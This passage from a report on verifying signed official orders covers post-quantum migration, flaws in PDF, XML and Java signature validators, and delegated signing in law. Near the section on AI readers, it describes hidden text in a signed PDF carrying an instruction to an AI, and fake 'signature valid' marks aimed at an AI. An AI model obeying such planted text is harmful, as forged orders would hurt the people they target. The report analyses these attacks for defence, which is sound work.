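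A bulk suspension may also leave many honest officials unable to sign new orders for some weeks, and a forger can use the suspension as an excuse for sending an unsigned order. During this period the company has to confirm orders directly with the courts.

### Quantum computers and the new signature standards

Estonia's certification authority still had sound keys in 2017, so verifiers could trust its announcement that other keys were weak. The failure of a whole algorithm could be much worse, because if the authority used the same algorithm, a forger might also be able to sign false certificates, timestamps and revocation responses. Suspending certificates would then do little good, since the forger could issue new ones.

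A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, including China's SM2 and the type Estonia adopted in 2017. No such computer is known to exist, but Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, tells US agencies that one may appear in the coming decade.

Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST has published two standards for post-quantum signatures:

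- **FIPS 204** defines ML-DSA. Its security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It is the more practical choice for most purposes.
- **FIPS 205** defines SLH-DSA, which depends only on hash functions. It is slower and produces larger signatures, but it would remain usable if someone found a weakness in lattices.

In an early version of hash-based signatures, the signer chooses a pair of secret numbers for each bit of the document's hash and publishes the hashes of all these numbers. To sign, the signer reveals the first number of each pair if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the published values. To sign a different document, a forger would need some of the unrevealed numbers, and could get them only by reversing the hash function. Each set of secrets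 is safe for just one signature, so SLH-DSA connects a vast number of sets to a single public key.

### The migration timetables

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives US agencies until the end of 2031 to use post-quantum signatures on their most important systems. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST's plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, meaning agencies may still use them but must accept some risk. A ban follows after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

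| Systems | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | The NSA's next deadline for post-quantum cryptography | 1 January 2027 |
| The UK's highest-priority systems | Complete the migration | End of 2030 |
| The most important US federal systems | Use post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
| Remaining US federal systems | Complete the migration | 2035 |

These dates may change. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that NIST is preparing an earlier timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

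PIV cards will have to change too. Vought asked the General Services Administration to set up a working group on adapting the federal identity system. A card can last six years, so one issued in December 2026 with an RSA key could still be in use a year after the 2031 deadline. Agencies may have to replace such cards before they expire.

The White House order applies to executive agencies, so it doesn't require the federal courts or the Government Publishing Office, which is part of the legislative branch, to adopt post-quantum signatures. An AI system will therefore probably have to check both old and new signature types for years.

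Old orders also need attention, because anyone who can break RSA could forge an order with a 2026 date. Archive timestamps made with stronger algorithms can protect genuine signatures, but an archive has to add them before RSA fails.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for protecting US national security systems, told operators of those systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use.

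Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) gave more details. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical and were there from the start, so replacing one manufacturer's chips would not remove them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

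OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms affected by their cryptography research, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the findings only weaken the affected cryptography or break it completely. They also haven't said whether the findings would let anyone forge a digital signature.

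These findings are separate from research that Anthropic published on 30 November, which describes a theoretical attack on lattice-based standards, including ML-DSA. An attacker would almost certainly need a quantum computer and enormous computing power. NIST (2026) assessed this research and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's assurance doesn't seem to address the unpublished findings.

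US and British agencies have tried to encourage a faster migration without causing panic. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he told journalists he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC left its 2030 deadline unchanged, but Whitehouse stressed that it wasn't optional.

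An AI company can't tell from this which signatures, if any, have become easier to forge. Rejecting every signature made with an older algorithm would block nearly all signed official orders, and the agencies' statements don't justify that. For orders whose effects it can't reverse, such as a demand for sensitive data that a foreign intelligence service might want, the company could still confirm the order with the issuing body even if the signature passes.

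### How a verifier can change algorithms quickly

Security specialists call the ability to replace algorithms with little disruption "cryptographic agility". Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats it as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. The NCSC warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is now developing faster than organisations are used to.

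Vought recommends software libraries that accept new algorithms as add-ons, and a settings file where administrators can change the algorithm without a new software release. He also wants agencies to keep an automated inventory of where they use cryptography. For a service that checks official orders, the inventory would need to cover its trust anchors, timestamp authorities and stored orders, so staff could quickly find everything that depended on a failed algorithm.

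The service also needs new trust anchors before the old ones fail. If a government announces its new root certificate in a message signed only with its old key, a forger who can already break that key can announce a false root certificate in the same way. The operator should therefore get the new root early and confirm it by another route, such as an official gazette.

During the change to post-quantum algorithms, an official could sign each order with both an older algorithm and a post-quantum one. A forger would have to break both algorithms, but only if the verifier requires both signatures. If it accepts either one, the forger can attack the weaker algorithm and leave the other signature out. The verifier also has to be able to switch an old algorithm off, since adding a new one doesn't stop forgeries made with the old one.

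Vought warns that these double signatures are complex and use a lot of resources, so he treats them as a temporary measure. Soghoian worries more generally that a rushed migration could take down important systems. A hurried update could also introduce faults into the program that checks signatures, so the operator should test the new algorithms on sample orders, both genuine and altered, well before it needs them.

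## Can the software that checks signatures be fooled?

Strong keys and algorithms don't protect against faults in the program that checks a signature. Researchers have repeatedly gotten forged files past the check without breaking any cryptography, by exploiting mistakes in this software or loopholes in the file formats it reads.

A signature covers a file's bytes, the numbers that make up the file. Other software turns those bytes into the page a person reads on a screen, or into the text or picture of the page that an AI reads. If the validator checks one part of the file and the viewer displays another, the reader can see a valid signature next to words the signer never approved.

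### PDFs that change after signing

A program can edit a PDF by adding new material at the end of the file. The addition may replace a page or attach a comment, and the viewer displays the updated version. PDFs need this feature because a second person's signature is also an addition. Each signature records which bytes it covers. An addition doesn't change those bytes, so the signature still matches them, and the viewer has to check whether the addition changed anything important.

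Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019), in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, tested whether 22 PDF viewers could detect changes to a signed file. For at least one altered file, 21 of them displayed false content and reported the signature as valid. A single file fooled 14 viewers. The only viewer that withstood every attempt was a Linux version of Adobe Reader from 2013.

Some viewers failed to detect additions that were slightly malformed. Adobe's main reader reported a valid signature instead of an error when information it needed to check the signature was missing.

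The team also fooled six of eight online validation services. One was a demonstration site running version 5.2 of DSS, the European Commission's validator. It returned "total-passed" for an altered file and reported that the signature covered the full PDF. Version 5.3.1 withstood the same attacks.

To fix this, the team proposed that programs accept a signature only if it covers the entire file, apart from the space that holds the signature itself. But if three people sign a document in turn, only the last signature covers the whole file, so the first two would no longer show as valid. The software makers instead programmed their viewers to look for dangerous kinds of additions.

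In *Shadow Attacks*, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021) got around those repairs by hiding content in the file before anyone signed it. US prosecutors draft the warrants that judges sign, so a dishonest drafter could prepare a warrant for one account and hide a second version, for a hundred accounts, in the same file. The judge would see the first version and sign. The drafter could then make a small addition that switches the display to the second version, which the signature already covers.

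Attacks of this kind worked on 16 of 29 programs. These attacks are less flexible than the 2019 ones, because the drafter can reveal only what was in the file when the judge signed it. In December 2020 the researchers listed 15 of the affected programs as fixed and 11 as unfixed. Adobe's repair compares the document with and without the later addition.

A third study, *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021), examined certified PDFs, whose authors can permit certain later changes, such as comments or further signatures. The researchers fooled 24 of 26 programs by using permitted comments and signature boxes to cover the original text with something else. The other two programs, both for the Mac, treated any added comment as invalidating the certification, which goes against the PDF standard.

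The US Government Publishing Office uses certified PDFs for official publications. An author can forbid all later changes to a certified PDF, but 11 of the 26 programs did not enforce authors' settings correctly. An AI service that checks a statute's PDF therefore needs a validator that enforces them correctly.

### Two programs that read one file differently

Some official documents are in XML, a format that labels each part of a text. An XML signature can cover just one labelled part, so the software has to find that part to check the signature. In a signature-wrapping attack, a forger rearranges the file so that the software checks the genuine signed part but uses a false one.

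The best-documented recent cases of signature-checking software being fooled involve SAML, an XML format for login messages. When an employee logs in through a central service, the service sends the application a signed SAML message with the employee's name. One of the EU's standard signature formats for documents also uses XML signatures, so software that checks official orders could have the same weakness.

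In March 2025, GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* described a flaw in ruby-saml, a software library that checks these messages. The library used two parsers, programs that turn a file into a structure of labelled parts. In some files, the two found different signatures.

Software checks an XML signature in two steps. It verifies the signature on a short block that contains a hash, then checks that the hash matches the message. Ruby-saml verified the signature on one block but took the hash from another, unsigned block, so both checks could pass for a message the signature didn't cover. Anyone who had a single valid signature from an organisation's login service could log in as any of its users.

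The maintainers repaired the flaw in version 1.18.0 but kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken programs that relied on the library. GitHub pointed out that using two parsers would have been safe if the library had taken the hash from the block whose signature it verified.

Another patched version, 1.12.4, was still vulnerable. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock*, from December 2025, explains that the patch blocked one attack but left the parsers interpreting the same XML differently. It also describes a second fault, in the step that puts XML into a standard form before hashing. When that step failed, the library continued with an empty result and accepted its hash as the hash of the message.

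Several PHP libraries had the second fault too. SimpleSAMLphp warned in *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) that its software would accept a fabricated login message, and told users to update. Two other tools, XMLSec and Shibboleth's xmlsectool, were not vulnerable. Trojanowska-Korepta's *CVE-2025-54419* (2026) analyses a similar flaw in the Node-SAML library that let someone with an ordinary account log in as a more privileged user.

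### Errors in the mathematics of checking

A flaw disclosed in 2022 caused recent versions of Java, a widely used programming platform, to accept a blank signature. It affected ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve method, in which a signature consists of two numbers. The verifier is supposed to reject a signature if either number is zero, but Java didn't check.

According to Hanno Böck, one step of the calculation needs the inverse of the signature's second number. Zero has no inverse, but Java's code gave zero as the answer. Multiplying by that zero made the rest of the calculation zero, so the program compared zero with zero. Java therefore accepted a signature made of two zeros on any document, with anyone's public key.

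According to Connect2id, which publishes a Java security library, Neil Madden discovered the flaw in November 2021 and Oracle released a fix on 19 April 2022. The official severity score was 7.5 out of 10, but Packet Storm's *Major Cryptography Blunder In Java Enables Psychic Paper Forgeries* reports that Madden would have given it a 10.

Connect2id had thought its library blocked the dangerous values before they reached Java, but it blocked only the pair of zeros and let other harmful values through. Ordinary tests could easily miss a fault like this, because Java still rejected a normal signature on an altered document. A company that tests its validator should therefore include signatures with impossible values as well as altered orders.

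The 2020 Windows flaw let an attacker impersonate a trusted certification authority. An elliptic-curve key works only with the specific numbers that define its curve. Windows could recognise an authority by its public key without checking that the certificate used the right numbers. An attacker could change those numbers to construct a private key that matched the authority's public key, and sign false certificates with it. The authority's real private key remained secret, unlike those on Estonia's weak cards.

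The flaw affected Windows 10, two versions of Windows Server, and any program that relied on them to check certificates. NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020) lists signed files and emails among the things at risk. The agency found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which released a fix in January 2020. ITPro's *NSA hands serious flaw to Microsoft rather than use it* quotes Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, as saying that the standards were sound and one implementation needed repair. Neither the NSA nor Microsoft knew of any attacks at the time.

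### Incomplete checks of certificates

A validator can do all the mathematics correctly and still rely on an outdated list of providers or revoked certificates. Some of the clearest examples come from a test event that ETSI held with the Commission in late 2019. *Technical Report of the Digital Signature Validation Plugtests* (Rizzo, Cruellas and Velez, 2020) records the problems participants found, including several in ETSI's draft rules.

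Under one draft, validators were to use a trusted list they had just downloaded even if its next update was overdue, and only give a warning. An existing ETSI standard required them to discard such a list, because an attacker could have substituted an old one, for example to hide a provider's loss of status. The participant who noticed the conflict recommended the stricter rule.

Another draft prohibited validators from limiting the age of revocation data. A participant warned that forged signatures could then go undetected. For example, if Laura Chen's agency had her certificate revoked but she kept her card, a validator could still be using an old revocation list weeks later and would accept whatever she signed with the card.

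The participants raised these as faults in the drafts, not as attacks that anyone had carried out. Strict checks can also reject genuine lists. On 16 August 2019 the EU published a new set of certificates for checking the Commission's list of trusted lists, but the list in use still needed the old set until a matching list came out on 4 September. A validator that followed the draft exactly could have rejected the genuine list for those 19 days, and its operator would have been tempted to switch the check off.

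### Why working validators disagree

Validators can also disagree when nobody is attacking them. At the ETSI event, 173 organisations from 42 countries submitted 1,195 signatures, checked each other's, and produced 50,641 validation reports. ETSI kept the individual results confidential and gave no overall rate of disagreement, but Rizzo and colleagues describe several of the causes.

| What the participants disagreed about | Why |
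|---|---|
| Whether to accept signatures that use SHA-1, an old hash function | The standard leaves the choice to each validator's policy |
| Whether a signature that names the wrong kind of algorithm is valid | At least one program ignored the mistake |
| Whether a certified device holds the signer's key | Some thought the certificate's own statement was enough, and others wanted confirmation in the trusted list |
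| Which identifier to give a signature in the validation report | The standard's wording was unclear |

SHA-1 affects security because researchers produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. The signing device affects the signature's legal grade, since a qualified signature requires a certified device. One country's software could therefore classify the signature on a judgment as qualified while another's classifies it as only advanced.

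ETSI has since revised its main validation standard, which may have removed some of these differences, but not those caused by each validator's policy.

### What is different when the reader is an AI

An AI may receive a PDF as extracted text or as an image of each page, and the two can differ. In one of the shadow attacks, the page displayed a false value, but text copied from it still contained the original. An AI working from the extracted text would read the original value while the person supervising it saw the false one.

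Hidden text can cause the reverse problem, even if nobody changes the file after signing. In another variant that Mainka and colleagues tested, an image covered some of the text, but a reader could still search for or select it. If a drafter hid a sentence this way, the judge would sign without seeing it, but the extraction software would pass it to the AI. The sentence might add an account to a warrant or contain an instruction to the AI. The signature would be valid because the hidden sentence was part of the file the judge signed.

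An AI that reads page images wouldn't see the hidden sentence, but a forger could fool it with a picture. SEC Consult's *Visual Signature Spoofing in PDFs* describes attacks aimed at the person viewing a document instead of the program validating it. For example, a forger might draw a green tick and the words "signature valid" on the page. The AI should get the validation result from the validator and ignore any claims on the page about whether the signature is valid.

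Page images also leave out useful warnings. Many of the attacks on certified PDFs were invisible on the page but showed up in the viewer's list of comments, which a careful person could open but an AI that receives only page images can't.

The Bochum researchers tested programs made for people, so their results don't show how often an AI would be misled. But one fault could do more damage in an AI service, because every copy of the system probably uses the same validator, and a file that fools one copy would then fool them all. If the validator is open-source, a forger can download it and test false orders privately until one passes. Using a mixture of programs gives some protection, though a single file fooled 14 of the 22 viewers in 2019.

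### Defences and their costs

The most useful defence is to act only on the bytes that the validator has verified. GitHub recommends this for login messages. With a PDF, the service can recover the version that the signature covers and give the AI only that. In the example of the dishonest drafter, the AI would then see the warrant for one account, as the judge did. However, the service would also discard legitimate additions, such as a case number that a clerk added after the judge signed.

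Recovering the signed version doesn't remove text that was already hidden when the judge signed. To find that text, the service can turn each page into an image, run optical character recognition on it, and compare the result with the text extracted from the file. Someone would probably have to review many harmless differences, as with WarrInt, the prototype for checking US warrants.

A service can also be stricter than the PDF standard and accept only files with no comments, no forms and no additions after the last signature. Mainka and colleagues conclude that a viewer cannot both follow the PDF standard and be secure. Some participants at the ETSI event had already tightened their checks in response to the 2019 attacks, while others thought the new restrictions went too far. Courts could avoid much of this conflict by applying a final signature or seal once all other changes are made,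 so that at least one signature covers the whole file.

A second, independent validator can catch a fault in the first. In 2020, according to the NSA, network equipment that didn't use Windows to check certificates would have rejected the false ones. But two validators will disagree about some genuine orders, and a person will have to check those. It can also be hard to tell whether two validators are independent. The Ruby and PHP libraries were separate products, but both relied on the same XML software, libxml2, and had the same fault.

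Finally, a service can refuse files that are ambiguous or malformed instead of guessing how to read them. GitHub found that checking for parser errors would have stopped at least one of the ruby-saml attacks, although the parsers would still have disagreed about other files. Many genuine files contain small errors that ordinary viewers tolerate, so this rule will block some real orders until the court sends a clean copy.

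## Does a valid signature show that the named official made the decision?

Even if the key is strong and the validator works perfectly, a valid signature shows only that somebody used the key. The named official may have told an assistant to use it, or may know nothing about the order. Ink signatures and wax seals raise the same problem, and English and American courts have dealt with it for about four hundred years.

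### Signing on someone else's instructions

An autopen is a machine that holds a pen and reproduces a person's signature. In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether a president could use one to sign a bill, since the Constitution says that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". The office's opinion, *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), concluded that a president may direct a subordinate to affix the signature but may not delegate the decision to approve the bill.

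The Office based this on what "sign" meant when the Constitution was written. In an English case of 1632, the court seems to have accepted that one officer of a royal forest could seal a document for all the officers if they agreed. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that a man could orally authorise someone to write his name on a bill of exchange, with the same effect as if he had written it himself. A Massachusetts court later listed a mark, a print, a stamp and "the hand of another" as ways of signing.

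Not everyone accepts this for bills. Blackman (2011), in *In sum, the President’s use of the auto-pen*, drew attention to an article that reached the opposite conclusion, at least when the president is not in the room. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?* describes how the question came up that year, when President Obama was abroad and planned to have his signature put on a bill in Washington.

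English law treats signing machines similarly. In *Ramsay v Love* (2015), the chef Gordon Ramsay argued that he was not bound by a guarantee for the rent on a London pub because his father-in-law, who ran his business, had signed it with a machine. The High Court held that he was bound because he had given his father-in-law wide authority to act for him.

Some orders need no decision by a judge. Under Rule 58 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the clerk normally prepares, signs and enters the judgment after an ordinary jury verdict, without waiting for the judge's direction.

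In law, it matters who made the decision and whether they authorised the signing, but the recipient of an order can't tell either from the signature.

### A presidential decision with no document

James Rosemond was serving several life sentences for his part in drug trafficking and a murder. He argued that he should go free because of a telephone call on 18 December 2020 between President Trump and two of Rosemond's supporters, the former American football player Jim Brown and his wife Monique. The Browns later declared under penalty of perjury that Trump had told them "I'm gonna do it" and had told the people with him that he wanted Rosemond home for Christmas. Trump left office a month later without signing anything to release Rosemond.

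A federal trial court dismissed the claim, holding that a commutation, which shortens a sentence, must be in writing. Agee (2024), writing for three judges of the Fourth Circuit appeals court in *Rosemond v. Hudgins*, held that it does not have to be. The Constitution gives the president the power of clemency without prescribing a form. A president could validly announce a pardon at a press conference, even if no document followed. Agee quoted a 1929 Justice Department memorandum, according to which only the president can exercise the power, but how it is recorded is "a mere detail".

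Rosemond still lost, because Trump's alleged words, such as "I want this done", expressed a wish about the future and did not complete the commutation. In the month after the call, Trump signed warrants covering 193 other people, which the court treated as supporting evidence that he knew how to grant clemency when he meant to. The judges also couldn't make the decision for him, because a commutation can leave a fine or a period of supervision in place, and nobody could tell from the call which terms Trump had in mind.

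Agee acknowledged that a written document will generally be the means of proving clemency to a third party, such as a prison warden. Suppose an AI that manages prison records had learned of the call. It couldn't have ruled out a commutation merely because there was no warrant. But it would have had no good evidence of one, so it should have left the release date alone and had someone ask the Pardon Office, where Rosemond's petition was still listed as pending.

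### The dispute over President Biden's autopen

In March 2025, Trump declared void Joe Biden's pardons of members of the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He said that an autopen had signed the pardons and that Biden knew nothing about them. According to Axios' *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"* (2025), he offered no evidence that the committee's members were behind the documents. Jeffrey Crouch, an expert on clemency, told Axios that other presidents had used autopens for pardons, and the law professor Kimberly Wehle said there was "no magic in the mechanism of a pardon". The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out that, after the Rosemond ruling, a pardon doesn't need a signature.

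None of this answers the allegation that Biden had not made the decisions. The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee investigated this allegation and interviewed 14 of his former aides. The committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) alleges that the aides hid a serious mental and physical decline and exercised presidential powers without Biden's direct authorisation.

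The committee's more specific findings concern paperwork. It describes poor control over the binder that held the president's decisions, and executive actions with no written authorisation or clear record of his approval. It also found irregularities in pardons and commutations from his last days in office, including some for family members. But Fortune (2025) reported that the Republicans gave no concrete example of a policy enacted without Biden's knowledge. They still deemed every action signed by autopen void unless evidence shows that Biden took it.

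Biden has maintained that every decision was his own, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Oversight Committee releases Biden cognitive decline and autopen report*. The committee's minority, House Oversight Democrats (2025), replied that the same 14 witnesses had consistently described him as fully engaged. These witnesses knew the most about how the White House worked, but they were also accused of the cover-up, and three of them had invoked their constitutional right to silence.

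The committee is right that an autopen signature is legal only if the president made the decision, because the 2005 opinion set that condition. A White House that uses an autopen ought to keep proof of the president's decisions. But a missing record doesn't show that Biden made no decision, and under the Rosemond ruling his decision didn't have to be in writing. The committee's rule would also put the burden on pardon recipients, who had no control over how the White House kept its files.

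In November 2025, Trump announced that he was terminating the executive actions Biden had signed by autopen (House Oversight Committee, *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Termination of Biden Executive Actions*, 2025). In December he vowed to cancel the pardons as well, but legal experts told PolitiFact that a social media post couldn't do that. The authorities would have to rearrest or prosecute a pardoned person, who could then sue. A federal court wrote in 1869 that a pardon cannot be revoked once it is complete.

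The Justice Department has mostly acted as though the grants were valid. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department had decided it could not legally block Biden's sentence reductions, and that federal prisons released nearly 2,000 people that summer. The Oversight Project, which wants the department to hold or rearrest them, complained in The Daily Signal's *Oversight Project Demands DOJ to Act on Trump Reversal* that the releases were continuing after Trump's declaration.

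In March 2026, a source told CBS News that prosecutors had closed the criminal investigation because they couldn't find a legal basis for a case, according to *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*. But Justice Department officials said it was still active, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026). No court appears to have held that the autopen made any of the pardons void.

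Some of the practical problems with Biden's clemency grants had little to do with the autopen. The Daily Signal's *DOJ Raised Concerns Over Biden Autopen Clemencies* reports that on 18 January 2025, two days before Biden left office, a Justice Department official warned in an email that one of his clemency warrants was "highly problematic". *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) describes other internal emails in which officials struggled to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the Office of the Pardon Attorney. These officials knew that the documents came from the White House, but they still had to find out what the president had decided.

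### When someone else uses the key

A digital signature would not have settled the autopen dispute, because an aide with the president's card and PIN could have made one. An aide with Judge Keller's card and PIN could do the same. Every file in this table would pass validation.

| Who used Judge Keller's card | Did she make the decision? | Does the signature count as hers? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Keller | Yes | Yes |
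| Her clerk, on her instructions | Yes | Doubtful, because EU law expects her to keep sole control of the key |
| Her clerk, without asking | No | No |
| A thief | No | No |

The legal practice in the second row doesn't carry over well to digital signatures. Courts have accepted for centuries that a judge may tell a clerk to stamp her name. If she instead gives the clerk her card and PIN, she may undermine the signature's legal grade, and she also lets the clerk sign anything else as her. The delegated certificates that US agencies use for absent officials are safer.

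People share cards mostly to save time. In 2007 an English hospital trust, South Warwickshire, let its emergency staff share a smartcard during a shift because logging in to the patient records system individually took too long. Those cards controlled access to records and didn't sign court orders, but staff in a busy court registry have the same reason to share signing cards, and nobody outside the registry would be able to tell if they did.

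Stolen credentials can do more damage. In January 2023, a hacker named Walter Delgatti used them to get into the systems of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration and runs a national database of arrest warrants. He entered a warrant for the arrest of Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice. The warrant was in Moraes's own name, as if he had ordered his own arrest, and the text ended with a slogan from President Lula's election campaign.

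Delgatti confessed and said that Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress and an ally of former president Jair Bolsonaro, had commissioned the intrusion. She denied it. In May 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted both and sentenced Zambelli to ten years in prison and Delgatti to eight years and three months.

The false warrant was in the official database, so looking it up at its source, the best check on a public US court order, would not have exposed it. Software that required a second official's key might have stopped it. An AI that read the text might also have stopped it, because the warrant had a judge ordering his own arrest. But Delgatti wrote this warrant to embarrass the courts. If he had named an ordinary suspect and copied the usual wording, the AI would have found nothing odd in the text.

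### Two meanings of non-repudiation

Vendors and technical standards often promise "non-repudiation", meaning that a signer cannot later deny having signed. In *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000), Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli found that engineers and lawyers used the word to mean different things.

To an engineer, non-repudiation is a service that produces strong evidence of who signed some data and that nobody has changed it since. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

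1. The signature verifies with Judge Keller's public key, so somebody used her private key.
2. Only Judge Keller can use that key.
3. Therefore Judge Keller signed, and she can't credibly deny it.

The mathematics supports only the first step, and the second was false for the Estonians whose cards contained the same key as someone else's.

In law, a person can always try to deny a signature. They may argue that it is a forgery, or admit making it but argue that it doesn't bind them because somebody obtained it by fraud or improper pressure. A stronger signature algorithm doesn't affect the second argument. If a prosecutor lies to a judge to get a warrant, the judge's signature is genuine, but the warrant may still be open to challenge.

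McCullagh and Caelli objected that the technical meaning of "non-repudiation" was entering legislation. A person who relies on a disputed paper signature normally has to prove that it is genuine. A law that adopts the technical meaning either shifts that burden to the alleged signer or removes their right to deny the signature. They thought this was unfair while people were signing on ordinary computers, where a malicious program can display one document and have the signer's smart card sign another.

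Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Ten Risks of PKI* (2000). Under some American state laws of the time, they wrote, you were responsible for anything signed with your certified key, even if a virus had signed it. They contrasted this with credit cards, where a customer can refuse to pay for a disputed telephone purchase and the merchant then has to show that the customer made it.

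### Who has to prove what

Statutes that shift the burden usually leave the named signer some way to answer.

| Law | What a court assumes | How the named signer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's Digital Signature Act (1995, since repealed) | A signature that verifies with a licensed authority's certificate is the subscriber's, who intended to sign | By evidence that rebuts the assumption |
| India's law of evidence | The subscriber made a secure electronic signature and intended to approve the document | By proving the contrary |
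| Germany's code of civil procedure, section 371a, for private declarations | A qualified signature that passes validation is authentic | By facts that raise serious doubt that the named person made the declaration |

Under the German rule, the signer only has to raise serious doubt, and doesn't have to prove that there was a forgery or who committed it. A police report of a stolen card, or proof of having been in surgery at 10:02, could be enough. The other side then has to prove its case in the ordinary way.

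Such rules are defensible because the signer can lock up the card, keep the PIN secret and report a theft, and the recipient cannot. If recipients had to be ready to prove who was at the keyboard, a digital signature would be worth little more than a typed name. The rules also give signers a reason to be careful.

The defence works less well for losses the signer couldn't have prevented. An Estonian cardholder in 2017 could not have discovered that the chip had generated a weak key. The card's manufacturer or the certificate provider may also hold the evidence needed to rebut a presumption. In the credit card system that Ellison and Schneier describe, businesses that can improve security bear much of the cost of fraud, so they have a motive to improve it.

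Forged official orders can also harm third parties, which debates about contracts tend to overlook. If a forger uses Judge Keller's card to demand a customer's messages from an AI company, the person most harmed is the customer, who is neither the signer nor the recipient. A presumption in the recipient's favour might help the company defend itself afterwards, but it would not get the messages back.

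Courts sometimes accept a denial. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a California car dealer wanted to send employee Ernesto Ruiz's claim to private arbitration and produced an agreement with his electronic signature. Ruiz didn't recall signing it. The dealer's business manager declared that he had, but she didn't explain how she knew, and the appeal court ruled for Ruiz. The dealer could easily have offered better evidence, for example by showing that only someone with Ruiz's login and password could have put his name there.

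Ruiz's signature was a typed name protected by a login, with no certificate and no statutory presumption. Well-documented cases of an official successfully denying a certificate-backed signature are hard to find. This may be because misuse is rare, but also because officials who lent out their cards may be reluctant to explain that to a court.

German law has a separate rule for official documents, which is a more useful model for an AI company. Courts presume that an electronic document is authentic if a public authority has put a qualified signature on it, as they do with paper documents that appear to come from an authority. But a court that has doubts can ask the authority or official named in the document whether it is genuine. A company can ask the same question without having to prove anything first.

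### The presumption of regularity

American courts have traditionally assumed that a genuine official document reflects a proper decision. Under the presumption of regularity, judges accept that officials have done their jobs properly and for the reasons they give, unless there is clear evidence otherwise. The case usually cited is *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), in which the Supreme Court presumed that an official had known the material facts when he sold off seized patents. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) points out that, oddly, the government itself wanted the sale undone, claiming that misrepresentations had induced it.

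Without the presumption, anyone who challenged a tax bill could make the government prove that each official involved had read the file. Since January 2025, however, many federal judges have refused to apply it or have doubted whether the government still deserves it. By November 2025, Just Security had counted more than 60 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information or statements, and 26 that raised concerns about disobedience of court orders. By March 2026, it had counted 90 cases of distrust.

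ProPublica reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticised Justice Department lawyers, and found more than 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption. In one immigration case, the government's papers listed a 2009 drug conviction for a detainee who would have been four years old at the time. Neither count measures how often the government's statements are wrong, because nobody has counted the cases in which the statements were accurate and judges did not comment on them.

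The dispute most relevant to an AI company concerned Justice Department subpoenas for the medical records of transgender children at a Rhode Island hospital. Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, blocked the demand. She found that the department had improperly presented the investigation as based in Texas and had falsely claimed that the hospital had not been in contact with it. The demand was not forged, so a signature check could only have confirmed that it came from the Justice Department.

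The department defends its lawyers' professionalism and good faith. It told ProPublica that one of its sharpest critics, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui, "was wrong on the law", and that the chief judge of his court had overruled him. About half of ProPublica's cases come from districts such as Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where Democratic appointees hear many of the challenges to the administration. However, appointees of both parties have made the criticism. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the department, argues for protecting the presumption in the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025).

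In 2026 the Supreme Court considered a related question in *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the president's power to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve. The government argued that courts should presume that the president's stated reasons are regular. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that review is deferential, but that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Justice Thomas objected that precedent required the Court to presume the reasons valid.

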